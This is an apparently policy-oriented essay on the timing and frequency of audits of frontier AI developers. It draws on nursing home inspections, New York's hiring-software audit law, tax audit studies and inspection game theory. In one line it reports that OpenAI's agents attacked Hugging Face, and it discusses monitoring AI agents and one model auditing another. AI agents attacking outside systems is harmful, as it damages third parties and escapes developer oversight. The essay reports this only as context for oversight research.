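Nurse staffing did not change, which surprised the coalition. If homes had stopped trying when inspectors stayed away, they would probably have cut spending on staff first. The stable staffing fits better with small problems accumulating because nobody came to point them out. Inspectors recorded the violations, so a longer gap also gave them more accumulated problems to find. The pandemic strained nursing homes while it delayed inspections, so the two effects are hard to separate. Delays have outlasted the emergency. KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* reports that 87 percent of homes had been inspected within 15 months as of May 2026.

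Lapsed inspections may matter even more for rare disasters, which are the main subject of AI safety frameworks. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* examined residents of nursing homes in the path of Hurricane Ian. Residents were more likely to be hospitalized after the storm if their home's building and fire safety inspection had lapsed, though they were no more likely to die. Among homes with an up-to-date inspection, those that had complied with the safety standards did no better than those that hadn't.

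The researchers suggest that homes prepare beyond the minimum when they expect a visit, or that inspectors give useful advice that never appears in the score. But badly run homes may be in districts with overstretched inspectors, which would produce the same pattern even if inspections had no benefit. If either of the researchers' explanations is right, an AI developer's audit result could be a poor guide to how it would cope with an emergency, even if the audit had helped it prepare.

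### Whether each extra inspection achieves less

Most of these studies compare few or no inspections with roughly one. California's regulator added a visit to workplaces that might otherwise have had none, Indonesia went from rare audits to guaranteed ones, and the nursing home delays stretched a yearly cycle towards two years or more. None compares four inspections a year with one. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence for starting to audit developers than for auditing them every quarter.

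For correction, simple arithmetic shows why returns should fall. Suppose a violation begins at a random time and continues until an auditor finds it. Audits come at equal intervals of T months, and each has an independent chance d of finding the violation. The next audit is on average half an interval away, and every miss adds a full interval. The average time until discovery is

T × (1/d − 1/2)

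| Audit frequency | Average months until discovery if d = 1 | Average months until discovery if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Once every two years | 12 | 36 |
| Once a year | 6 | 18 |
| Twice a year | 3 | 9 |
| Four times a year | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Monthly | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If each audit has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, adding a second audit each year cuts the average delay before discovery from 18 months to 9. Two more audits save another four and a half months, and eight more after that save only three. Better audits can do more than extra ones, since doubling the detection probability of a single yearly audit to 100 percent cuts the delay from 18 months to 6. The real advantage of better audits is probably larger, because repeated audits are rarely independent and tend to miss the same violations.

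Yearly audits can also be too slow for fast-moving companies. After 18 months, a developer may have withdrawn the model concerned and released several others. The auditor would then be correcting a procedure the company no longer uses.

There is less evidence on where returns start to fall in practice. The nursing home delays are consistent with diminishing returns, since they did the most harm where the gap between inspections was already long. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) suggests that returns fall slowly near the current rate of about one inspection a year. In the paper's simulation, 25 percent more inspections would save about 25 percent more lives, although each inspection becomes less efficient as the frequency rises.

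Extra inspections can also fail because inspectors check the wrong things. An experiment in India by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, more than doubled factories' chance of inspection without making the regulator any more likely to identify extreme polluters. In Chile, more frequent visits to fish sellers backfired as the sellers learned how to evade them. In an earlier, non-experimental paper, Telle found that Norwegian plants with a higher chance of inspection had fewer violations but higher emissions, and suggested that the regulator's own policy might have created incentives for this. Higher compliance is useful only if following the rules reduces harm, which may not be the case in AI because developers write much of the standard that auditors will apply.

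### New York City's yearly audits of hiring software

The nearest AI precedent for a yearly audit is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023 after two delays. It covers software that screens or scores people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

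For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. Employers that don't use a covered tool have nothing to publish, so the other 95 percent were not necessarily in violation.

Employers also largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules limit this to cases where the software's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override the others. An employer can publish nothing and say that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many. Outsiders can't tell that employer from one that uses no software or one that is breaking the law.

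The city department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it had received two in two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the state's auditors placed 12 test calls to complain about hiring software, operators sent only three to the right place, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

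Better call handling would have had a limited effect, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). They are least likely to know when the employer has failed to notify them as required, so the worst violations generate the fewest complaints. AI developers' employees are better placed to report violations than job applicants, but someone harmed by a model will rarely know whether its developer skipped a test.

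The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to the vendor's post. If all 17 were real violations, the department's detection probability was about 6 percent. At that rate, the department would need 12 independent reviews to have an even chance of catching a given violation. But repeating the same method would probably find little more than the first review did, because the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

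Local Law 144 thus required a yearly audit, but there was almost no check on whether employers carried it out. Illinois's task is easier because it has only a few large developers to watch, and each must publish a summary of its audit. An official with a list of the developers could find a missing audit in an afternoon. Finding a careless audit would take much longer, since the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the report.

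## How tax audits change later behaviour

How soon an auditor should return depends on how long the last audit continues to improve compliance. Studies of workplace inspections have put this at either one year or five. Researchers can measure it better with tax audits, because tax authorities audit some people at random and nearly everyone files another return the next year, audited or not, so both groups can be followed for years. Most of the tax studies cover individuals and small businesses. The few on large companies are more relevant to frontier AI developers, because both can afford good lawyers and often work under rules that are open to interpretation.

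### How long one audit keeps working

Over eleven tax years, the British tax authority picked more than 53,000 returns at random for audit. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) compares the taxpayers picked with others who were eligible but not picked. The average audit uncovered about £830 in unpaid tax. Over the next five years, an audited taxpayer reported about £1,230 more tax than they otherwise would have, one and a half times what the audit itself uncovered. The effect peaked in the second year and had almost disappeared by the eighth.

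The peak came late because the audits were slow. On average, an audit ended 14 months after the taxpayer filed the return, and by then more than half of the taxpayers had filed the next one. A five-year effect lasts a little under four years when counted from the end of the audit.

Only people who had made errors changed their behaviour. Four years later, they were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report a higher tax bill than before the audit, whether or not they had paid a penalty. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) found the same split in random Norwegian audits that carried no penalties, where non-compliant taxpayers complied better for five years. This looks more like people correcting mistakes than fearing punishment. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, used auditors' judgments of whether self-employed people had meant to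 break the rules. Among those who had made honest mistakes, the gain from better compliance after five years was worth 340 percent of the tax the auditors had uncovered.

Advani and colleagues considered three explanations for why the effect fades. If an audit changed people's view of the penalty, the effect should be permanent. If an audit changed how likely they thought they were to be caught, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. If an audit gave the tax authority accurate information about their income at the time, the effect should fade fastest for the income that varies most, because that information goes out of date soonest. The results fit the third explanation best. Six years after its peak, the effect on pension income was still about 80 percent of that peak, while the effect on self-employment income and dividends was close to zero after three years.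 These estimates are noisy. When they compared different kinds of income received by the same person, the more variable kind faded faster in eight of ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

American evidence is similar. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) studied random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and found that people with volatile incomes quickly returned to their pre-audit reporting habits.

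Advani and colleagues suggest that auditors should revisit people with self-employment or dividend income after about four years, but can wait longer to revisit pensioners. A frontier developer is more like a sole trader than a pensioner because its models and test procedures change quickly. Once the auditor's record of those models and procedures is out of date, the developer can again make claims that nobody can check against that record.

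The table shows how much this matters, assuming that a fixed share of the auditor's still-accurate findings remains accurate from each year to the next. The shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

| Still accurate after one year | After two years | After four years | Time until half is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 1 year |
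| 25% | 6% | Under 1% | 6 months |

If a developer replaces half of its procedures each year, an auditor who returns after four years has to start almost from scratch. Some things change more slowly, such as who in the company can block a release, so an auditor could check those less often than the tests.

Later improvement also affects how much an audit is worth. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of American earners brings in more than $12. Most of that comes after the audit. Using random audits, Boning and colleagues found that the change in later behaviour produced at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself. They found similar deterrence at all income levels, whereas DeBacker and colleagues found that sophisticated taxpayers responded less.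 Both results can be right, because many high earners have simple tax affairs. A developer with a legal department is clearly more like the sophisticated taxpayers.

### The bomb crater effect

Some laboratory experiments by Luigi Mittone and others suggest that people declare less of their income for tax just after an audit. Participants, often students, earn money over many rounds and decide how much of it to declare, with a random chance of an audit in each round. Researchers call the drop in compliance after an audit the "bomb crater" effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to hit the same spot.

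The participants were wrong to think that another audit was less likely soon after the last one, because the chance of an audit was the same in every round. But a company that has just had its fixed yearly audit knows that the next one is months away.

Another possible explanation for the laboratory result is that participants are trying to win back the money they lost in the audit. Some of the drop may also be arithmetic, because a person who declared everything in one round cannot declare more in the next.

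The bomb crater effect is hard to find among individuals outside the laboratory. Advani and colleagues did not find it in Britain, even when they looked separately at people with and without errors. They also cite a laboratory study that used real taxpayers instead of students and found no such effect. Real taxpayers seldom know their chance of an audit, so having one may convince them that the authority is monitoring them, whereas laboratory participants who know the exact odds learn nothing from an audit about how often audits happen.

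Taxpayers can learn from an audit how good the auditor is. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it.

Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) found something similar among small business taxpayers. Audits that led to a bigger tax bill raised reported income the following year by 64 percent, while audits that led to no extra tax lowered it by about 15 percent. Some taxpayers in the second group may have hidden income without being caught and concluded that they could hide more. Others may have been overcautious and learned that they could legally claim more deductions. The British study found no such drop among people with correct returns, so the 15 percent figure is uncertain. If the first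 explanation is even partly right, a careless audit of an AI developer could be worse than none, because the developer's managers would learn what the auditor misses.

A cheap audit may also have less effect than a thorough one. By 2023 the IRS was doing about 85 percent of its audits of individuals by post, at an average cost of $564, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds among about 380,000 self-employed people. Audits in person raised the tax people later reported by 42 percent if they began before the next return was due, and by 21 percent if they began later. Postal audits that began before the next return was due lowered reported tax by 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second.

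Many people apparently don't notice that a postal audit is an audit. In a survey of people who had been through one, most said they had never been audited. About 40 percent of people who get the letters don't reply. That can't be the whole explanation, because postal audits that started later raised reported tax by 26 percent, and the researchers don't know why the timing mattered so much. The IRS also chose these taxpayers because it suspected them, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched them with unaudited taxpayers, which they did using more than 200 variables. The study is still a reason to be wary of making audits of AI developers more frequent by turning them into remote document reviews.

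### Large companies and the chance of an audit

Companies seem to become less cautious about tax after an audit. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive about tax for a few years after an audit and then cut back sharply. (An aggressive tax position lowers a company's bill but might not survive an IRS challenge.) In laboratory experiments, people's compliance drops immediately after an audit and then recovers. The companies' slower response looks more like a calculation about when the next audit was due than a mistake about the odds of one. The researchers found the pattern consistent with strategic behaviour, and with companies revising their estimate of the risk over time.

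More frequent audits leave less time for that kind of drift, and some evidence suggests that they reduce tax avoidance by large companies. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012), in *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, estimated that when a public company's chance of an audit rises from 19 to 37 percent, it pays additional tax equal to nearly 2 percent of its profit, or about 7 percent of its tax bill. For a company with $10 billion in annual profit, that is almost $200 million a year.

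This estimate comes from observational data rather than an experiment. Hoopes and colleagues estimated each company's chance of an audit mainly from its size and the year, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. The result held when they tried several methods of ruling out such differences. Choi and Kim later used generative AI to identify audits from companies' own disclosures, and they also found that audits reduce tax avoidance, but with some reduction in investment and employment. Companies may be more likely to disclose audits that go badly for them, which would make the average effect of an audit look larger than it is.

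### Companies that expect an audit every year

Illinois will require an audit of every large developer each year, so the closest comparison is with companies that know they will be audited. The IRS has long audited some of the largest American companies every year. Under its Coordinated Industry Case programme, a team of specialists spent much of the year at each company's offices. The IRS chose companies for the programme mainly by size and complexity, using a points system based on measures such as assets, sales and foreign taxes.

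Ayers, Towery and Seidman, in *Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty*, used confidential records to identify 405 companies that first entered the programme between 2000 and 2011. They matched these with similar companies outside the programme and with others that had been in it for at least four years. Entering the programme made no detectable difference to how much tax a company reported or paid.

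The programme did change the companies' expectations. They set aside more money in their accounts for tax they might have to pay later, which suggests that they now expected to lose more disputes with the IRS. Settlements with the IRS were also larger for companies in the programme. The programme therefore raised money mainly because auditors found and rejected tax positions that companies kept taking.

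Companies may have carried on partly because the IRS, even with a team in the building, couldn't examine every transaction, so any one tax position still had a fair chance of escaping notice. A company that might avoid an audit also has a reason to avoid looking suspicious, for example by keeping the profit it reports to the IRS close to the profit it reports to shareholders, but that reason disappears once an audit is certain.

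In a 1995 experiment, the state of Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, reports that people on low and middle incomes paid more, especially if they had more opportunity to evade. But people on high incomes reported much less income than similar people who got no letter, according to *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), by the same economists. They suggest that rich taxpayers saw the audit as a negotiation, and that if an auditor was going to argue about the return anyway, it made sense to start with a low figure and let a professional adviser defend it.

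An AI developer could likewise adopt the most convenient reading of a vague commitment in its safety framework, expecting the auditor to accept that reading or agree to a compromise. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a reading of this kind, though no audit was involved.

Tax audits are an imperfect guide to audits of AI developers. Much tax avoidance is legal, or at least arguable, so a company that keeps avoiding tax under yearly audits may not be breaking any rule. A developer that skips a required test has less room to argue that it complied, so an audit it knows is coming might deter it more. But the IRS can demand unpaid tax at the end of an audit, which produced most of the programme's benefit, while the Illinois auditor can only write a report. Unless the attorney general acts on that report or its publication embarrasses the developer, nothing forces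 the developer to fix what the auditor finds.

Audits can also change who works at a company. *Tax Audits and Accounting Labor Investment*, a 2026 conference paper, estimates that companies respond to IRS audits by hiring about three more accountants, an increase of 5.3 percent. The new staff might prevent mistakes or help the company defend its positions better in the next audit. Similarly, an AI developer that hires people to prepare for audits could improve its testing or only its paperwork.

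### Settling questions before the return is filed

Since 2005, the IRS has run a voluntary programme called the *Compliance Assurance Process*, in which large companies work with the agency to identify and resolve issues before they file their tax returns. According to the agency's page on the programme, this also reduces the need for an audit later. Applicants must be publicly traded American companies with at least $10 million in assets (IRS, 2025). They apply in the autumn and hear in February whether the agency has accepted them.

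The IRS says that the programme improves compliance, but the companies in it are probably not typical. They volunteer to show the IRS their affairs as they go along, which a company with something to hide is unlikely to do. The agency also keeps out companies with a backlog of open returns. When its new tax year starts, a returning company can generally have no more than one filed return and one unfiled return open, according to the agency's *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period*. A good compliance record among members could therefore reflect who joins rather than the programme's effect.

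Releasing a model is the AI developer's equivalent of filing a tax return. An auditor who followed the work during training could settle, before release, which tests and safeguards the framework requires for that model. This would have suited the GPT-5.3-Codex case, where the argument about what the framework meant began only after the release. It would also catch a premature release before it happened, whereas a later audit can only record it. But the auditor would have to answer quickly enough to keep up with the developer, and an auditor who has approved a release may be reluctant to criticise it later.

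### Records held by someone else

In tax research, the most effective check is often a record that the taxpayer doesn't control. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters made people report more of the income that the authority could learn about only from them. Neither changed their reporting of income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority.

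Audits had little unreported income to find where outside records already covered it, as they do for wages. Advani and colleagues found that people in Britain failed to report 26.1 percent of self-employment income but only 3.5 percent of wages. They cite Danish figures of 14.9 and 1.1 percent. Self-employed people may be less careful with paperwork, which would explain part of the gap. Even with outside records, 28.5 percent of the British taxpayers with wages reported them incorrectly, but usually by small amounts.

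Employers report on all their employees, while the British tax authority audited fewer than one return in thirty each year. More audits of wages would achieve very little in these countries, so auditors can spend their time on income that nobody else reports.

For frontier developers, several other organizations hold records that could serve the same purpose.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could check |
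|---|---|---|
| Computing time and number of chips used | Cloud companies | Whether a training run passed a legal threshold or one in the developer's framework |
| When customers first got access to a model | Business customers and resellers | Whether the developer published its report by the time of release |
| Dates and results of outside tests | External evaluators | Whether the tests took place before release, and whether the developer described them accurately |
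| Attacks or misuse involving a model | Affected companies and security firms | Whether the developer reported an incident on time |

The last of these has already proved useful, since it was Hugging Face, by OpenAI's account, that told OpenAI about its agents' attack.

Computing records would fill the largest gap, because outsiders can't currently tell when a model has reached a compute threshold that calls for new tests. A regulator could use a cloud company's bills to estimate roughly how much hardware a developer used and decide when to ask questions. The bills couldn't prove a violation, because they wouldn't show how much of that hardware went into one model or how much the developer had gained from better algorithms.

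Employers' reports also work because most employers have little to gain from helping an employee cheat. A cloud company may have more to gain from helping a developer cheat if the developer is one of its biggest customers or if it owns shares in the developer. Google trains its models largely in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company has records of that computing. Regulators could ask chip makers or electricity suppliers instead, but those companies' records are cruder.

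When outside records cover one part of a company's conduct, violations may also move to the parts they don't cover. Indonesian officials, for example, gave jobs to relatives once auditors were certain to check the accounts. Cloud companies and customers can't see how a developer uses an unreleased model internally, how well it protects its model weights or why it judged a worrying test result acceptable. An auditor who can get dates and quantities from outside records has more time to examine these matters.

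## When inspections should be random and when scheduled

Economists' models of inspection favour fixed dates over surprise audits in several common situations, even though a company that knows the date of its next audit also knows when it can relax. The best timing depends on the size of the sanction, how long evidence of a violation lasts, what kind of work the company does, and whether the company believes that the regulator will keep inspecting.

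### Why neither side can settle on a fixed choice

In the simplest inspection game, a company chooses whether to comply, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, without knowing what the other has chosen. Kolokoltsov and colleagues illustrate it with these payoffs, the company's first and the inspector's second:

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
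| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the company complies. But inspecting a compliant company wastes money, so the inspector would rather stay away. The company then does better by violating, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect again. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would gain by switching.

The outcome is stable only if both act at random, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. If the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time, violating earns the company nothing on average, the same as complying. If the company violates a quarter of the time, the inspector loses 0.5 on average whether it inspects or not. At these rates, neither can do better by changing how often it inspects or violates.

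In the general version, g is again the gain from a violation, which the company loses if the inspector catches it, d is the detection probability and F is the fine. An inspection costs c. In equilibrium,

chance of an inspection = g / (d × (g + F))

chance of a violation = c / (d × (g + F))

Suppose a violation is worth $200,000 to the company, the fine is $1 million, and an inspection costs $100,000 and has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. The inspector then inspects one time in three, and the company violates one time in six. Doubling the chance of detection halves both rates.

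A larger fine also reduces violations in this version, but only because the inspector keeps the fine and so has more reason to inspect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite earlier work by George Tsebelis in which a larger penalty makes enforcement rarer and leaves the crime rate unchanged. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues get the same result in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), where they apply the game to training AI models, with one model answering questions and another deciding which answers to audit. The two models don't reliably settle into the equilibrium, because each keeps adapting to the other. A regulator and a company could similarly cycle between lax and strict enforcement.

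Full compliance is impossible in this game because an inspector who expected it would stop inspecting. Most models of inspection timing avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and follows it even when it expects to find no violations.

### One inspection a year

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should tell drivers where they are. If there are G police officers on Z miles of road, and drivers don't know where, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is G/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if the fine K multiplied by that chance is less than V, the value to them of speeding for a mile. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on those G miles and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore deters more speeding when

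K × G/Z < V < K

The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a regulator can afford an average of one inspection a year, and an inspection reveals only whether the company is complying that month. The regulator can randomize the timing with a constant inspection hazard, meaning that the chance of an inspection in the next month is always about 8 percent, however long ago the last one was.

Random timing secures more compliance than a known date only if the sanction is more than about 12.5 times what the company saves by not complying for a month. If the sanction is 20 times the monthly saving, the expected sanction under random timing is 1.6 times the saving, so the company complies all year. If the sanction is 10 times the monthly saving, the expected sanction is only 0.8 times the saving, so the company never complies. A known date secures one month of compliance in both cases.

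A regulator could also combine the two approaches by announcing an inspection season and choosing dates at random within it. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), an earlier version of Lazear's paper, describes a similar policy, in which the California Highway Patrol announced that it would check for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway over a holiday weekend. Drivers knew which road would be patrolled but not where on it they might be checked. With a nine-month season and the same average of one inspection a year, the monthly chance of inspection during the season rises to 10.5 percent, which is just enough for a sanction of 10 times the monthly saving to deter violations.

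| Sanction, as a multiple of the monthly saving | Months of compliance: random all year | Known month | Random within the longest season that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional police crackdowns, or periods of intense surveillance, can be part of the best enforcement strategy, and find support in Belgian police data on speeding. A crackdown raises the chance of detection enough to deter people for a while, whereas the same number of patrols spread evenly might deter nobody.

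An auditor can also announce or conceal which controls an audit will cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a fault in each one checked. If the auditor picks the eight at random, the chance of catching a given fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three. A sanction of just over three times the gain from a fault would deter faults in all 20 controls. If the auditor names the eight in advance, a sanction of 1.25 times the gain is enough to deter faults in those eight, but not in the other 12.

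Random timing is harder to combine with a law that requires one audit every calendar year. If the regulator picks one month of each year at random, the chance of an audit that month starts at one in 12 in January and rises to 100% in December if none has happened yet. After the audit, the company knows it won't be audited again until the new year, an average of five and a half months later. Game theorists studied a similar problem during the Cold War, in which an arms inspector had a limited number of visits and the other side could count them.

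If the chance of an audit is always the same, regardless of when the last one took place, a developer audited in March could be audited again in April. But with an average of one audit a year, 37 percent of years would have no audit and 26 percent would have two or more. A legislature that wants an audit every year has to give up some unpredictability or pay for random checks on top of the yearly one.

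### Incentives and information

Lazear's model is about deterrence alone, but regulators also inspect to find out how well a company is doing. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) covers both purposes. In its model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random times, and effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection costs money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality. There are no fines; the firm cares about inspections because they affect its reputation and hence its income.

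Effort now pays off only if the firm's quality is still high when the next inspection comes. An inspection T years away therefore counts for

e^(−(r + λ)T)

of an inspection today, where r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income and λ is the rate at which events that can change its quality arrive. If r is 0.1 and λ is 1, an inspection three months away counts for 76 percent of an immediate one, and an inspection a year away counts for 33 percent. The firm makes a full effort only if the average of this figure, over all the dates when the next inspection might come, never falls below a threshold. The threshold is higher when effort costs more.

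With a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so the gaps between inspections must be short enough to motivate it even then. This makes the incentive stronger than necessary as the next inspection approaches. If an inspection is equally likely at every moment (a constant hazard), the regulator can keep the incentive at exactly the level needed for full effort, which minimizes inspection costs.

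Making inspections random can greatly reduce how many are needed. With the values from one of Varas and colleagues' illustrations, the threshold is 22 percent. Fixed inspections have to come every 1.4 years, but random ones need to come only every 3.2 years on average. Random inspections can be less frequent because the next one might always come very soon, and the firm gives the most weight to inspections that come soon.

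If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed inspection dates are better than random ones. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so another visit would teach it almost nothing. Its knowledge then goes out of date, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best time to inspect again is when there is enough new to learn to justify another visit, and the regulator can work out that date in advance.

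When both purposes matter, the best policy often starts with an inspection-free period. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list for random inspection at a constant hazard. The table uses the same values to compare three policies that provide just enough incentive for full effort. The one-year inspection-free period in the middle row is an example, since the best length depends on how much the regulator values information.

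| Policy | Inspection-free period | Inspected as soon as it ends | Average gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | None | None | 3.2 years |
| Mixed | 1 year | 57% of firms | 2.4 years |
| Fixed dates | 1.4 years | All firms | 1.4 years |

Fixed dates tend to work better when inspections are cheap, because a regulator that inspects often to gather information also gives firms enough incentive to maintain quality. Random dates tend to work better when maintaining quality is expensive for the firm, or when quality can change very quickly. If quality can change quickly, a firm that knows the inspection date can neglect its work for most of the year and improve just beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues found that American nursing homes do something like this.

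### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that the best timing depends on what the inspected party's work is meant to achieve. In the model, an employer hires an agent, such as an entrepreneur or a safety engineer, for a long project. Breakthroughs arrive at rate λ_G while the agent works, breakdowns arrive at rate λ_B while the agent shirks, and either one ends the project. In the basic version, each inspection reveals whether the agent has shirked since the last one, and the employer fires the agent if so.

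If λ_B is greater than λ_G, the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in guarding a nuclear plant. An agent who shirks knows that the project may collapse before a distant inspection, so only an inspection that might come soon deters much shirking. The best policy in this case is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that an inspection is always equally likely to come soon.

Fixed intervals between inspections are best if λ_G is greater than λ_B, meaning that the work mainly produces breakthroughs, as in a start-up. Shirking delays the breakthrough, so an agent who shirks will probably still be on the project at the inspection date. A hardworking agent may finish before then, which saves the employer the cost of inspecting.

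In Ball and Knoepfle's illustrations, random inspections cost about 24 percent less than fixed ones when breakdowns dominate and about 70 percent more when breakthroughs dominate. If the breakdown and breakthrough rates are equal, random and fixed inspections cost the same.

That last result differs from Lazear's because the two make different assumptions about how long evidence lasts. Suppose inspections happen once a year on average, and each finds any violation since the previous inspection, not only one in the current month. A company that violates until a fixed inspection date saves 12 months of compliance costs. If inspections are random with a constant hazard, it also saves 12 months of costs on average. Ignoring discounting, a sanction of more than 12 times the monthly saving deters the company under either schedule, so making inspections unpredictable does not improve deterrence.

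Ball and Knoepfle also study the more realistic case in which shirking only sometimes leaves evidence for an inspection to find. The longer the agent shirks, the more likely it is that such evidence exists. A second inspection soon after a clean one will probably find nothing new, which is a reason to space inspections out. In this case, fixed intervals are best even if λ_B is somewhat greater than λ_G.

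If λ_B is much greater, the best policy is again an inspection-free period, followed by a chance of an immediate inspection and then a constant hazard of inspection. In one of the paper's examples, if the unit of time is a year, the inspection-free period lasts a little over four months. The employer then inspects immediately with about 68 percent probability, and otherwise waits about another five months on average. Better detection shortens the inspection-free period because a new violation shows up sooner.

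This schedule is nearly the same as the one in Varas and colleagues' model, where the regulator waits because it already knows what an inspection would find. Ball and Knoepfle's employer waits instead because there may not yet be any evidence to find.

Random inspections become more attractive if evidence of shirking can disappear once the agent goes back to work. When it disappears quickly, random timing is best, because an agent facing a scheduled inspection can shirk for most of the period and still pass by working hard at the end, like a student cramming for an exam.

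### A developer that does research and maintains safeguards

A frontier AI developer does both kinds of work. It tries to invent better models and better safety tests, and it must also protect its model weights from intruders, block misuse and monitor its AI agents. Neither inspection model covers a company that does several kinds of work at once, but each can be applied to one kind of work at a time.

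| Work | What happens if the developer neglects it | Timing the models favour |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights, blocking misuse, monitoring AI agents | A serious incident becomes more likely | Random |
| Developing a safety test that doesn't exist yet | The test arrives later | Fixed |
| Assessing a new model's risks | Officials and customers lack information when they need it | Fixed, before release |

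In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an employer inspects because the agent would otherwise not do the research. AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to seek breakthroughs in capability, and a regulator doesn't need to encourage them, so being innovative isn't a reason for developers to have mostly scheduled audits. The argument for fixed dates applies to research that the market rewards less, such as developing a test of whether an AI model can work independently for long periods. OpenAI has said it doesn't have such a test. An inspector who made a surprise visit halfway through that research would mostly find unfinished work.

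The main reason for a fixed review before release is to update what the regulator knows. In Varas and colleagues' model, the regulator's uncertainty grows gradually after an inspection, but a new AI model can make much of the last audit out of date in a day. Regulators should therefore probably review a new model when it is ready, even if the last audit was recent. The company would know roughly when to expect this review, but that matters less when the main purpose is to learn about the model.

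Whether a scheduled audit can detect a lapse in safeguards depends largely on the records. If staff skip a required test, the gap may still be visible a year later. But if they switch off a monitoring system for three months and turn it back on before the audit, the auditor may see nothing wrong. A log that staff cannot alter would reveal the shutdown whenever the auditor arrived. Better logs would make scheduled audits more effective and reduce the need for surprise audits.

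### Whether the regulator keeps its promise

All these arguments for random inspections assume that the regulator carries out the policy it has announced. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a regulator that would rather save money by skipping inspections. If it skips a random inspection, the company can't tell, because a long gap could be due to chance. If it misses a fixed date, the company notices at once, stops believing the threat of inspection and stops complying. The regulator keeps to its schedule to avoid this. In this model, fixed inspections are therefore at least as good as random ones when the regulator can't bind itself to its announced policy.

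Their best policy without commitment also rewards companies for admitting violations. A company that reports a violation pays a fine but is not inspected until it says it is complying again. If an inspection finds a violation that the company hid, the company receives the maximum penalty. The initial fine for reporting has to be low just after an inspection and higher later on, because a company that has just been inspected has plenty of time to fix the problem secretly before the next inspection.

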